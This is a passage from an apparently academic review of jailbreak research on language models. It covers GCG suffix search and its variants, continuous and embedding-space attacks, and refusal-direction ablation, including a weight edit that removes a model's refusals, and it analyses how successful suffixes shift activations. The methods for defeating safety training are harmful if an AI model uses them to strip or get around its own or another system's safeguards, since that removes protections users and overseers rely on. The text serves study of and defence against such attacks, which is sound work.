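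LeVi and colleagues explain the head start using the model's activations. They averaged the activations for requests with a suffix and for requests without one, and took the difference between the two averages as the attack's direction. During GCG's search on Llama 2, these directions became very similar across requests and moved further away from the refusal direction. They conclude that each attack follows a single "compliance direction", and that a good starting suffix has already pushed the request some distance along it.

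The shared direction plausibly explains why suffixes transfer, but the evidence is indirect. Runs that begin from the same 20 tokens add much the same text to every request, which would make the differences similar even if those tokens had nothing to do with compliance. LeVi and colleagues use the starting loss to measure progress along the direction. Its correlation with the number of steps to success was 0.46, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in steps. Choosing a start by its loss works, whether or not the direction is the reason.

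*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) attributes the advantage to attention instead. It reports that existing or handcrafted jailbreaks give a search a strong head start in "hijacking", in which the suffix suppresses the model's representation of the request. The two explanations are compatible because a suffix could shift the activations toward compliance by taking over attention.

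### Greedy steps, breadth and depth

If local minima are the problem, a search might do better by choosing steps less greedily or following several paths. Xiao (2026) argues in *TACS* that GCG's rule of keeping the swap with the lowest current loss is shortsighted. In GCG runs on Llama-3 8B, the loss fell steadily while the success rate stayed low for a long time and then rose in irregular bursts. After about step 350, further reductions in the loss raised the success rate little or not at all.

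In those curves, the loss keeps falling but the number of jailbreaks doesn't rise, which suggests that the loss has become a poor measure of success. This is unsurprising, since the loss tracks only the target opening. The curves don't show that the search was trapped in a local minimum, because the loss would then have stopped falling.

Xiao kept how GCG proposes candidates but changed how it chooses among them. The new score gives extra weight to the first words of the target and adds an estimate of how much the next step could gain. A correction keeps the search from relying too heavily on this score. When one suffix was fitted to 20 requests and tested on 200, the success rate rose from 20.5% to 96.0% on Llama-3 8B and from 30.8% to 77.8% on Llama 2.

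Without the look-ahead term, the rates were still 80.5% and 67.5%. Most of the improvement didn't depend on looking ahead, so Xiao's diagnosis of shortsightedness can explain only part of it. More important for the question of difficulty, GCG was already testing enough useful swaps to break Llama-3 8B on nearly every request, but was discarding them.

*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared one long search with several short ones. The method makes ten short runs, continues the four most promising suffixes and picks the best one overall, using the same 500 total steps as a single GCG run. On Llama 2, the success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%.

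If a 500-step run succeeds half the time, the restart formula implies that ten independent 50-step runs do better only if each succeeds more than 6.7% of the time. Very short runs may succeed less often than that, because many searches are still improving late in the run. One compromise is to start several short runs and continue only the best few.

Using several runs probably helps, but this experiment doesn't show by how much, because the method also changes the rule for selecting suffixes. The new rule favors suffixes that work on many of the training requests and do well on the hardest ones, while GCG selects by average loss. Using the new rule only to choose the final suffix gave 65.2%, and using it only to choose which runs to continue gave 55.0%. No variant combined several runs with GCG's rule at both stages. When Xiao and colleagues varied the number of runs at a fixed total of 500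 steps, several runs generally did better than one, but more runs weren't always better.

There are other reasons for caution. The method cut the search time from 471 to 195 minutes, but an equal number of steps should take about the same time unless the short runs were done in parallel. The caption for a second set of results, with suffixes fitted on the model Yi-1.5-9B, describes the standard deviations as placeholders. The baseline, GCG, had a success rate on Llama 2 of 43.7% here and 30.8% in *TACS*, with the same number of steps, the same test requests and the same judge. That difference is more than a third as large as the gain from the new method.

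### Searching with mixtures of tokens

Restarts and better selection work around the fact that token swaps are large jumps. Continuous relaxation removes the jumps. Each position in the suffix holds a mixture of tokens, and the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings:

$$e = \sum_{v} w_v E_v, \qquad w_v \ge 0, \quad \sum_v w_v = 1,$$

where $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$ and $w_v$ is its weight. The search can now move a small amount of weight from one token to another. For small steps the linear approximation is accurate, so the gradient that ranks whole-token swaps so poorly becomes a good guide. One forward and one backward pass are enough to adjust every position at once, and there is no need to test hundreds of candidates.

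The difficulty returns at the end, because an attacker who can only send text must convert the result to real tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 2, and the loss is $(e-1)^2$, where $e$ is the embedding. Either token has a loss of 1, while an equal mixture has an embedding of 1 and a loss of 0. Converting the mixture to either token raises the loss back to 1, and this increase is the projection gap. In a real suffix, the gap affects every position, and the tokens also influence each other, so small errors can add up.

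Methods differ in how they try to keep the gap small. Projected-gradient methods take a gradient step and then move the result back to the nearest allowed point. If the allowed points are valid mixtures, this tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Cakar and colleagues describe a stricter version called PEZ, which measures the loss at the nearest real tokens on every step but applies the gradient to a continuous copy of the suffix. The search can then build up small changes, but a mixture lowers the loss only if its nearest real tokens do. In their tests, however, PEZ did poorly at finding jailbreaks.

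Sparsity-increasing methods start with unrestricted mixtures of tokens at each position and gradually reduce how many tokens can have any weight, until only one remains. This lets the search move freely early on and leaves little to convert into discrete tokens at the end.

Gumbel-Softmax achieves a similar result through a temperature. Each token has a score $\phi_v$, and its weight is

$$w_v = \frac{\exp((\phi_v+g_v)/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp((\phi_u+g_u)/\tau)},$$

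where $g_v$ is random noise that helps the search leave local minima and $\tau$ is the temperature. Ignoring the noise, two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 have weights of 73% and 27% at $\tau=1$, and 99.3% and 0.7% at $\tau=0.2$. Lowering the temperature during the search therefore turns the mixture into a nearly pure token. This is a homotopy method that works on the input. Wang and colleagues' version instead smooths the problem by changing the model's weights.

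Cakar and colleagues built their Soft-GCG search on Gumbel-Softmax. They expected to need ordinary GCG steps at the end to close the projection gap, but the purely continuous search matched GCG without them, and mixed runs did better with a larger share of continuous steps. On Llama 2 7B, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware.

The time saving is large, but the success rates are less certain. Cakar and colleagues produced only one suffix per configuration in their long runs and judged success by the absence of refusal phrases. In another experiment in the paper, a GCG suffix scored 76% by that measure and zero according to two classifiers. The comparison shows that a continuous search can suppress refusal phrases as well as GCG does in a fraction of the time, but not that either search obtained harmful answers.

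Even so, the result bears on Zou and colleagues' 2023 comparison, in which two continuous methods never succeeded on Llama 2. That failure now appears to depend heavily on how a method converts mixtures into tokens, although it had looked like evidence that the projection gap was a basic obstacle.

### Attacking the embeddings directly

Someone who runs the model on their own computer can feed it vectors in place of token embeddings, without converting the vectors back to text. This embedding-space attack has even more freedom than a search over mixtures, which can reach only points between real tokens.

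In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) added such vectors after harmful requests and adjusted them by gradient descent, with no limit on their size. They counted a request as broken if the vectors worked at any step of the optimization. By this measure, the attack succeeded on every request to every model tested, except on Vicuna, where the attack with a single vector succeeded on 99.4% of requests. For comparison, they quote Zou and colleagues' GCG results of 56% on Llama 2 and 99% on Vicuna.

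LeVi and colleagues ran GCG and an embedding attack, which searches continuously, on the same two models. The embedding attack succeeded on all 50 requests from every starting point. On Llama 2, it took a median of 14 steps from random tokens and 14.5 from repeated punctuation. GCG took 340 steps and succeeded on 22% of the requests from random tokens, compared with 185 steps and 50% from repeated punctuation. The starting point hardly affected the embedding attack but made a large difference to GCG.

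The embedding attack counted as successful if the model produced the exact target opening, while GCG counted as successful if the reply had no refusal phrases. But a model can produce the opening and then refuse. Schwinn and colleagues saw signs of this on Llama 2, where a stricter count that judged only the first reply with the target opening gave success rates as low as 68.5%. Further attempts raised the figure to 100%, so the embedding attack still beats GCG in a fairer comparison, but one pass of it is less decisive than the figures of 100% suggest.

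The continuous and discrete attacks target the same model, so if the continuous attack succeeds easily where the discrete one fails, the obstacle must be the restriction to real tokens. Either no string of real tokens works, or working strings exist but are hard to find. On Llama 2, GCG's perfect score from good starting suffixes favors the second explanation.

### Do embedding attacks leave the region that safety training covers?

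A defender of safety training can object that this comparison is unfair. Developers train a model on text, so its training inputs are all embeddings of real tokens. An attack that uses other vectors tests the model on inputs that training didn't cover, and almost any network will misbehave on inputs far from its training data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) calls embedding attacks considerably more powerful than attacks on text, but acknowledges that their vectors are out of distribution and correspond to no words. The attack might simply be overpowering the model, since the vectors can be any size and each contains thousands of numbers.

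If so, one would expect garbled replies, or vectors that work only on the request they were fitted to. Schwinn and colleagues found neither. Under attack, the replies had lower perplexity, meaning their text was more predictable, and on most models they were significantly more toxic. Low perplexity can come from repetition as well as fluency, so this is only partial evidence that the replies were coherent. A single set of vectors fitted to half of the requests also worked on close to 100% of the others, again counting a success at any stage. Because the search had never used those other requests, the vectors couldn't have contained answers to them and must have changed something more general about how the model responds.

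Attacks on embeddings may not need to move far from real tokens. *Embedding Poisoning* (2025) reports that minimal changes to the embeddings of a request's most sensitive words can suppress refusal while preserving the meaning. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) likewise alters the embeddings of the existing words instead of adding new vectors. If small changes are enough, refusal fails on inputs close to the training data, and the defender's reply is much weaker.

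The results from random noise offer less support than they appear to. Biroli found that with 10,000 noisy versions of each request, at least 357 of 400 requests produced a reply that a stricter judge called harmful. But that judge labelled 0.3% of replies harmful in one set of tests, and people disagreed with about a fifth of those verdicts. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about six false positives per request, which could account for many of the apparent successes.

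The reply also can't explain the results that end in real tokens. Soft-GCG uses mixtures of tokens during its search but ends with text, and the reused suffixes in LeVi and colleagues' experiment were text throughout. A developer could have included such strings in safety training. Developers can also train a model on altered embeddings, so training could in principle cover other vectors too.

The defender is right, though, that unrestricted embedding attacks are a poor way to compare models. In LeVi and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 and Vicuna were almost equally easy to attack through their embeddings. Starting from repeated punctuation, the attacks took a median of 14.5 steps on Llama 2 and 13 on Vicuna. From the same start, GCG succeeded on 50% of requests to Llama 2 and 98% to Vicuna. An attack that always succeeds can't reveal a difference in safety training. By Schwinn and colleagues'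 stricter count, attacks succeeded considerably less often on Llama 2 than on the other models, and their success rate on it rose when they could use more vectors. Some of Llama 2's resistance therefore remains without the vocabulary constraint.

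## The refusal direction and the wider geometry around it

An embedding attack changes the input embeddings, which the layers then process as usual. Directional ablation changes the activations between layers, so its success depends on how the model represents refusal, not on which inputs a search can find.

### Removing and adding a direction

If $\mu$ is a model's mean activation for harmful requests at one layer and token position, and $\nu$ the mean for harmless ones, the refusal direction is the difference of means $\mu-\nu$, an arrow from the center of the harmless group to the center of the harmful group. Dividing it by its length gives a direction $r$ of length 1. Removing this direction from an activation $x$ gives

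$$x' = x-(x\cdot r)\,r,$$

and adding it with strength $\alpha$ gives

$$x' = x+\alpha r.$$

Suppose $x=(3,4)$ and $r=(1,0)$. The product $x\cdot r$ is 3, so removal gives $(3,4)-3(1,0)=(0,4)$. Adding $r$ with $\alpha=2$ gives $(5,4)$. The second coordinate stays at 4 in both cases. The length of $r$ matters for removal. With $r=(2,0)$, the formula would give $(3,4)-6(2,0)=(-9,4)$, where the first coordinate overshoots zero.

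Addition moves every activation by the same amount, but removal turns $(3,4)$, $(1,4)$ and $(-2,4)$ all into $(0,4)$, erasing their differences along $r$, so the two operations aren't opposites. Harmless requests also may not average zero along $r$. If their average is −2, removal pushes them toward the harmful side, which is one reason to check how removal affects ordinary replies.

A difference of means does not account for how widely individual activations scatter. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares it with a probe, a classifier trained to separate individual examples. In the comparison, 96% of the mean difference's length lay in the plane where the activations varied most, compared with 47% for the probe's direction. The difference of means therefore does not always give the direction that best separates individual examples.

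### The evidence for a single direction

Each layer and token position yields its own difference of means, so Arditi and colleagues had to choose one. They averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, using only the fixed tokens that the chat template places between the user's request and the model's reply. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gave 160 candidates. They scored each candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, using the log-odds that the reply would begin with a typical refusal token, such as the "I" of "I cannot".

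The chosen direction was the candidate whose removal lowered this score most on harmful requests, among those that met three conditions. Adding it had to make a refusal token more likely than not on harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction from the last few might work only by blocking the word "I". The chosen layer ranged from 21 of 80 in Llama 2 70B to 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B.

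Arditi and colleagues then tested whether refusal depends on the direction by removing it at every layer and position while the models answered 100 new harmful requests. The unmodified models, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, refused nearly all of these requests. With the direction removed, they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, the researchers added the difference of means at the layer it was taken from while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. This second result varied more across models. For Llama-3 70B, the chosen direction barely met the condition for causing refusal, with average log-odds of refusal of 0.13, equivalent to a probability of 53%.

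Editing the weights has the same effect as removing the direction while the model runs. The edit replaces each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W'=W-rr^{\top}W$, which can't write anything along $r$. The edited models scored within about a point of the originals on most tests of general ability, but all 13 lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

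The edit applies to every request, so the fairest comparison is with a single GCG suffix fitted to many requests at once. With each model's default system prompt, the success rates on HarmBench were:

| Model | Weight edit | One suffix for all requests | One suffix per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 20.0% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 5.5% | 36.0% |
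| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 75.5% | 83.5% |

On the Llama models, editing the weights worked about as well as adding one fixed string. Without the system prompt, the edit's success rate rose to 61.0% on the 13B model and 62.9% on the 70B model.

Llama 2 evidently responds much more strongly to its instructions than Qwen does, and it can still refuse because of them after losing the refusal direction. Llama 2's system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, but when Arditi and colleagues gave the same prompt to the edited Qwen 7B, its rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Across 12 different system prompts, the edited Llama 2 7B averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and the edited Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9.

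Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, studied this kind of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They asked how many directions it takes to control a behavior reliably. One was enough for refusal that comes from safety training, even when a system prompt also told the model to refuse harmful requests, and adding more helped little. But removing that direction hardly affected a model told to refuse everything. Using five directions derived from such refusals also failed. It had little effect on Llama and made Qwen's replies incoherent.

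The failure may be partly due to how Wang, Miehling and colleagues found those five directions. For safety refusals, they took activations from before the reply began, but for instructed refusals they took them from the end of a finished reply, long after the refusal was determined. Another set of five directions might work. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that "the refusal direction" can turn every kind of refusal on or off.

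### Cones of directions

A model may have more than one effective refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for others, adjusting the direction while keeping the model's weights fixed. Their loss rewards a direction if removing it makes the model answer harmful requests and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. A third term penalizes any change that removal causes in replies to harmless requests. Removing the resulting directions worked about as well as removing the difference of means, and did 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average.

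They then looked for whole regions of working directions. A refusal cone with perpendicular edges $b_1,\dots,b_N$ contains every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1+\dots+\lambda_N b_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,$$

apart from zero. In two dimensions it is a quarter of the plane. The weights $\lambda_i$ can't be negative because a reversed direction would work against refusal.

A cone contains infinitely many directions, so Wollschläger and colleagues checked each cone by sampling. They drew 256 directions at random, removed each one separately and measured how often the model then gave harmful answers. If all 256 had worked, one could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.2% of the cone's directions fail. In practice, the directions varied in how well they worked. Cones of up to five dimensions worked in every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 model tested, but the least effective sampled directions became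 much weaker as the dimension grew, especially in small models. The number of dimensions therefore depends on the success rate one requires.

Each direction in a five-dimensional cone works more or less on its own, so an attacker can choose among them and doesn't have to remove five. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) also makes the point that refusal can be represented in several dimensions without an attacker having to remove several directions.

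A cone can form even when refusal depends on a single direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two components is above 5. A harmful request is at $(3,3)$, and a harmless one is at $(0,0)$. Removing either component from the harmful request leaves a sum of 3, and removing any direction between them leaves less, so the model complies in every case. Adding 6 along any of these directions to the harmless request gives a sum of at least 6, so the model refuses. Every direction in the quarter-plane therefore passes both tests, even though refusal depends only on the sum.

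In a version of this toy model with more dimensions, each edge of the cone contributes a smaller share of the sum, so removing one has less effect. Wollschläger and colleagues similarly found that higher-dimensional cones worked less well and that their edges degraded first. Their cones could reflect either several mechanisms of refusal or one mechanism with many partial substitutes.

### Why a right angle is not independence

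To separate these possibilities, we need to know whether two directions work independently. If $r$ and $v$ are at right angles, removing $v$ from an activation leaves its component along $r$ unchanged at that point in the network. But that component can still change in later layers, which compute from the altered activation. Suppose $x=(3,4)$, with $v$ along the first axis and $r$ along the second, and the next layer adds half of the first component to the second. Normally the result is $(3,5.5)$. If we remove $v$ first, the result is $(0,4)$, so the component along $r$ is 4 instead of 5.5.

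Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect in real models. They trained a refusal direction at a right angle to the difference of means, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a related case, in which pushing activations toward a compliant persona suppresses refusal. The cosine between the persona and refusal directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. A push of length 1 would therefore directly lower the refusal component by just 0.18 or 0.28, so most of the effect must be indirect.

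Wollschläger and colleagues call two directions representationally independent if removing either one leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. They added a term to their loss that penalized such changes, measured at the last token of harmful prompts, and found several directions that nearly met this definition. Each worked better than a random direction, although later ones were weaker. On Gemma 2 2B, the success rate kept rising as more of these directions were removed together, and with four it passed the rate for removing the difference of means. Removing several difference-of-means directions taken from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

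The evidence supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, because two directions can have no effect on each other and still contribute to the same decision. In the toy model, the two components are independent by this definition if no layer mixes them before the sum, and removing both lowers the sum more than removing one. The search also trained every direction on replies the model produced with the difference of means removed or added, which may have kept it from finding directions that work differently.

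### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, beyond their abilities or based on a mistaken idea of what a model is. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate difference-of-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, which is an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

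Those figures show more overlap than they might seem to. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) points out that two independently chosen directions in 3,584 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. Their typical cosine is around 0.017, so a cosine of 0.5 indicates a large shared component.

Joad and colleagues then added each of the 11 directions while the model answered 200 requests, half of which it should refuse. All the directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals in both halves. On Gemma, at the strength reported in detail, refusals rose to between 92% and 100% of the requests it should refuse and between 93% and 100% of the rest. Lower strengths give better evidence, because differences between directions are hard to see when the model refuses nearly everything. At those strengths, the trade-off between correct and mistaken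 refusals was also similar across directions, though refusals rose somewhat more gradually for the directions unrelated to safety.

The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals that stressed its not being human, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues explain this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into a few active features from a large dictionary. They found a small core of features common to all 11 kinds and a long tail specific to particular topics or styles.

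Removing directions showed larger differences than adding them. Removing the general safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the unanswerable or unsupported requests. In a test on a pool of all kinds of refusals, removing one direction derived from a mixture of the 11 sets reversed 87.1% of refusals on Qwen 7B, 69.5% on Llama-3 8B and 81.1% on Gemma. Removing the general safety direction reversed only 12.5%, 14.1% and 1.8%. These low rates are hard to reconcile with the elimination of most safety refusals unless the pool contained few of them. If the results for the mixed direction hold up, one direction can control many kinds of refusal, provided that it is derived from varied enough examples.

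Differences also appear between reasons for refusal and between languages. Across 213 matched sets of four prompts, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that, at every layer, prompts refused for lack of knowledge and prompts refused for safety resemble each other less than their matched controls do. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the Belarusian refusal direction is close to the English one, while the Bashkir direction has a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one at layer 30. But the Bashkir signal peaks at layers 35 to 40, so the low cosine at layer 30 partly reflects this later peak rather than a difference in direction.

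### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent harm, refusal or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their label as functional.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Activations at the last token of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, clustered by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the difference-of-means directions at these two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

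Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to distinguish them. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the model normally says "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They infer that only the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of the request.

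A reader of their summary objected that answering "No" differs from declining to answer, which might undermine the claim that the refusal direction produces real refusals. The authors replied that the direction may work in a shallower way, by eliciting refusal words. That reply weakens the cake example, because a push toward words like "No" would favor that answer whether or not the model's judgment had changed. The bomb example is better evidence that the direction doesn't represent harm. Asked about making a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", but in the authors' example the refusal direction changed this to "No", which amounts to calling the request harmless.

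Harmfulness directions can also reflect trivial differences between requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed one at the last token of the request in each of 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the identity of that token explained the results. For example, if harmless requests end in a full stop more often than harmful ones, a difference of means will partly measure punctuation.

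The separation between the harm and refusal directions also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B they overlap most around layer 12 and are nearly perpendicular by layer 27. The same pattern appeared in five model families. Arditi and colleagues' procedure had chosen layer 12 for the closely related Llama-3 8B, so it may have taken the refusal direction from the layer where it is hardest to distinguish from the harm direction.

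Chua and colleagues found that jailbreaks written in ordinary language affect the harm and refusal directions differently at layer 27. A role-playing prompt lowered the refusal component but left the harm component high. Requests reworded by another model lowered the harm component but left the refusal component high, and the target model still complied. The second result conflicts with the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, and it shows that a high refusal component late in the network doesn't guarantee a refusal.

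The training that turns language models into assistants seems to act mainly on the step from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families before and after this training. Simple classifiers could already detect harmful requests from the models' activations beforehand, and the training did not systematically improve this detection. But in all 18 models, it increased how much the MLPs raised the likelihood of refusal words over compliant ones when a request was harmful.

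Weng and colleagues also studied six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that reason before they answer. Harm remained detectable throughout the reasoning, but the strong push toward refusal came only when the answer began. Their measure counts words that typically open a reply, so it would probably miss a decision the model had reached earlier and expressed differently. Reasoning may still make the refusal direction less useful for control. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

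### Correlation, control and normal use

A direction can correlate with refusal without controlling it. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) tested several directions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. Each one ranked a harmful input above a harmless one at least 80% of the time, but after removing them, the paper concludes that recognizing harm doesn't control refusal.

Conversely, strong control over refusal at a layer doesn't guarantee that an equally simple rule will predict the model's own choices. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) report that adding the refusal direction at layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B induced refusal 93.8% of the time. When they used 75 features at the same layer to predict which harmful requests the unmodified model would refuse, they were right 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for always guessing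 the more common outcome. Many features that respond to harmful content even predicted compliance. They had chosen the features for separating harmful from harmless requests, so other features might predict refusal better.

Being able to control a model's behavior by intervening on a direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows why with a small network. In a version of its example, an input $x$ produces three internal values, $(x,0,x)$, and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. An input of 1 gives the values $(1,0,1)$ and an output of 1, while an input of 3 gives $(3,0,3)$ and an output of 3. Replacing the first input's component along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ with the second input's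 changes the values to $(2,1,1)$ and the output to 3, as if the direction carried the input. But the output changes only because the intervention makes the second value nonzero, which never happens when the network runs normally.

An effect that is too large is a warning sign. In a real language model, replacing one direction in an MLP's output reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while replacing the entire output did not reduce it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses this example and argues that the network itself does not produce such an effect. It adds that the size of an effect can't show that the direction is the model's own variable.

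By these standards, Arditi and colleagues' direction correlates with the difference between harmful and harmless requests by construction, and their interventions show that it can control refusal. There is also some evidence that models normally use this direction. It comes from activations that ordinary requests produce, and adding it shifts activations by the distance between the harmful and harmless groups. A suffix that stops a model from refusing also lowers the component along the direction. Chua and colleagues' reworded requests are evidence against a fixed link between the direction and refusal.

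There is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the directions Wollschläger and colleagues found, because gradient descent selects directions by their effect and can find one that works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Joad and colleagues say their interventions don't establish how refusal comes about. Zhao and colleagues' results are evidence for two controls with different effects, but they don't show how much of the model's ordinary refusal depends on one acting through the other.

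### Why text may not reach what an edit can

Even if refusal depended on a single component $x\cdot r$, an attacker would still have to find a string that lowers it, and that could be hard. Every layer up to $x$ helps determine how $x\cdot r$ depends on the string, and a function with one output can be as irregular as a function with many. A cryptographic hash function is an extreme example. Its output is a single number, but nobody knows a much better way to find an input with a small output than trying inputs one after another.

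Directional ablation also intervenes in many places, even though it targets only one direction. Arditi and colleagues removed the component along that direction twice per layer at every token position. A 100-token prompt in a 32-layer model therefore involves 6,400 removals before the reply begins. If a layer writes the component back, the next removal takes it out again.

A suffix has no such access. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a suffix can't change the activations at the request's tokens, including whatever the model has computed there about harm. It can affect only its own positions and later ones, where it has to keep the refusal component low while later layers still attend to the request. A harmless request easily produces a low component, but the attacker needs one while the harmful request is still in the prompt.

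*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves a stronger limit, that adding a direction almost surely moves the activations to a state that no prompt can produce. Intuitively, texts form a discrete set while activations vary continuously, so an arbitrary shift will nearly always land between the states that texts can reach. Prompts may still jailbreak the model, because an attacker needs only a state in which it complies, not that exact state. The paper leaves open how close ordinary text can come. Wollschläger and colleagues found suffixes that lowered the activation along one of their independent directions in Gemma 2 2B, and these produced jailbreaks 36% of the time.

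## What successful suffixes change inside the model

Directional ablation stops refusals by removing one component of the activations. Arditi and colleagues tested whether a working suffix lowers the same component. They ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests that it refuses, first with each request alone, then with a suffix known to jailbreak the model, and then with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix was a control, because adding any text might change the activations.

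At the last token before the reply, the activations for harmful requests without a suffix had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The similarity stayed high with random suffixes, but the successful suffix lowered it to about the level measured for 128 harmless requests.

Arditi and colleagues traced part of this drop to attention. Each attention head adds a vector to the residual stream, and projecting that vector onto the refusal direction gives the head's direct contribution to refusal. With the working suffix, the eight heads that normally contribute most contributed far less, and much of their attention shifted from the request to the suffix.

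As the paper acknowledges, this result comes from one suffix on one small model. The suffix was also unusually strong and works on many requests. Random text is a loose control because it differs from a working suffix in everything that GCG's optimization changes. A closer control is a suffix that GCG optimized but that still fails.

### Measuring a suffix's effect

Ball and colleagues had many such failures to compare with successes among their 10,000 GCG suffixes per model, 100 for each of 100 requests. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers tried every suffix on the 99 requests that GCG had not used to produce it, which gave 990,000 pairs of request and suffix per model. A success on one of these pairs is a transfer.

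Suppose $a$ is the activation at the end of the instruction for a request alone, $a'$ is the activation with the suffix added, and $r$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Ball and colleagues define three quantities:

- Refusal connectivity is $a\cdot r$, the request's component along the refusal direction before any suffix.
- Suffix push is $a\cdot r-a'\cdot r$, the amount by which the suffix lowers that component.
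- Orthogonal shift is the length of the rest of the change, $\|(a'-(a'\cdot r)r)-(a-(a\cdot r)r)\|$.

If a suffix moves an activation from $(3,4)$ to $(1,6)$ and $r=(1,0)$, the refusal connectivity is 3 and the suffix push is $3-1=2$. Removing the component along $r$ leaves $(0,4)$ and $(0,6)$, so the orthogonal shift is also 2.

A suffix that moved the activation to $(1,2)$ instead would have the same push and the same orthogonal shift, even though the second coordinate moved in the opposite direction. With thousands of dimensions, far more changes produce the same orthogonal shift, so it measures how much else changed but not what changed.

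The example also shows that a cosine can drop partly because of changes perpendicular to the refusal direction. The cosine with $r$ falls from 0.60 at $(3,4)$ to 0.16 at $(1,6)$, but it would have fallen only to 0.24 if the second coordinate had stayed at 4. This limitation applies to Arditi and colleagues' comparison, which used cosines.

Ball and colleagues also plotted the cosine with the refusal direction for the three most and three least successful suffixes on each model. The most successful suffixes lowered it substantially, and the least successful barely changed it. Since GCG produced both groups, optimization alone doesn't explain the drop.

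### What predicted transfer

To compare the three quantities, Ball and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each model. The regression uses all three quantities and their pairwise products to predict whether a suffix works on a request, with a separate baseline for each request and each suffix.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
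| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained | 0.688 | 0.495 | 0.592 | 0.194 |
| Variance explained, with baselines | 0.837 | 0.871 | 0.833 | 0.661 |

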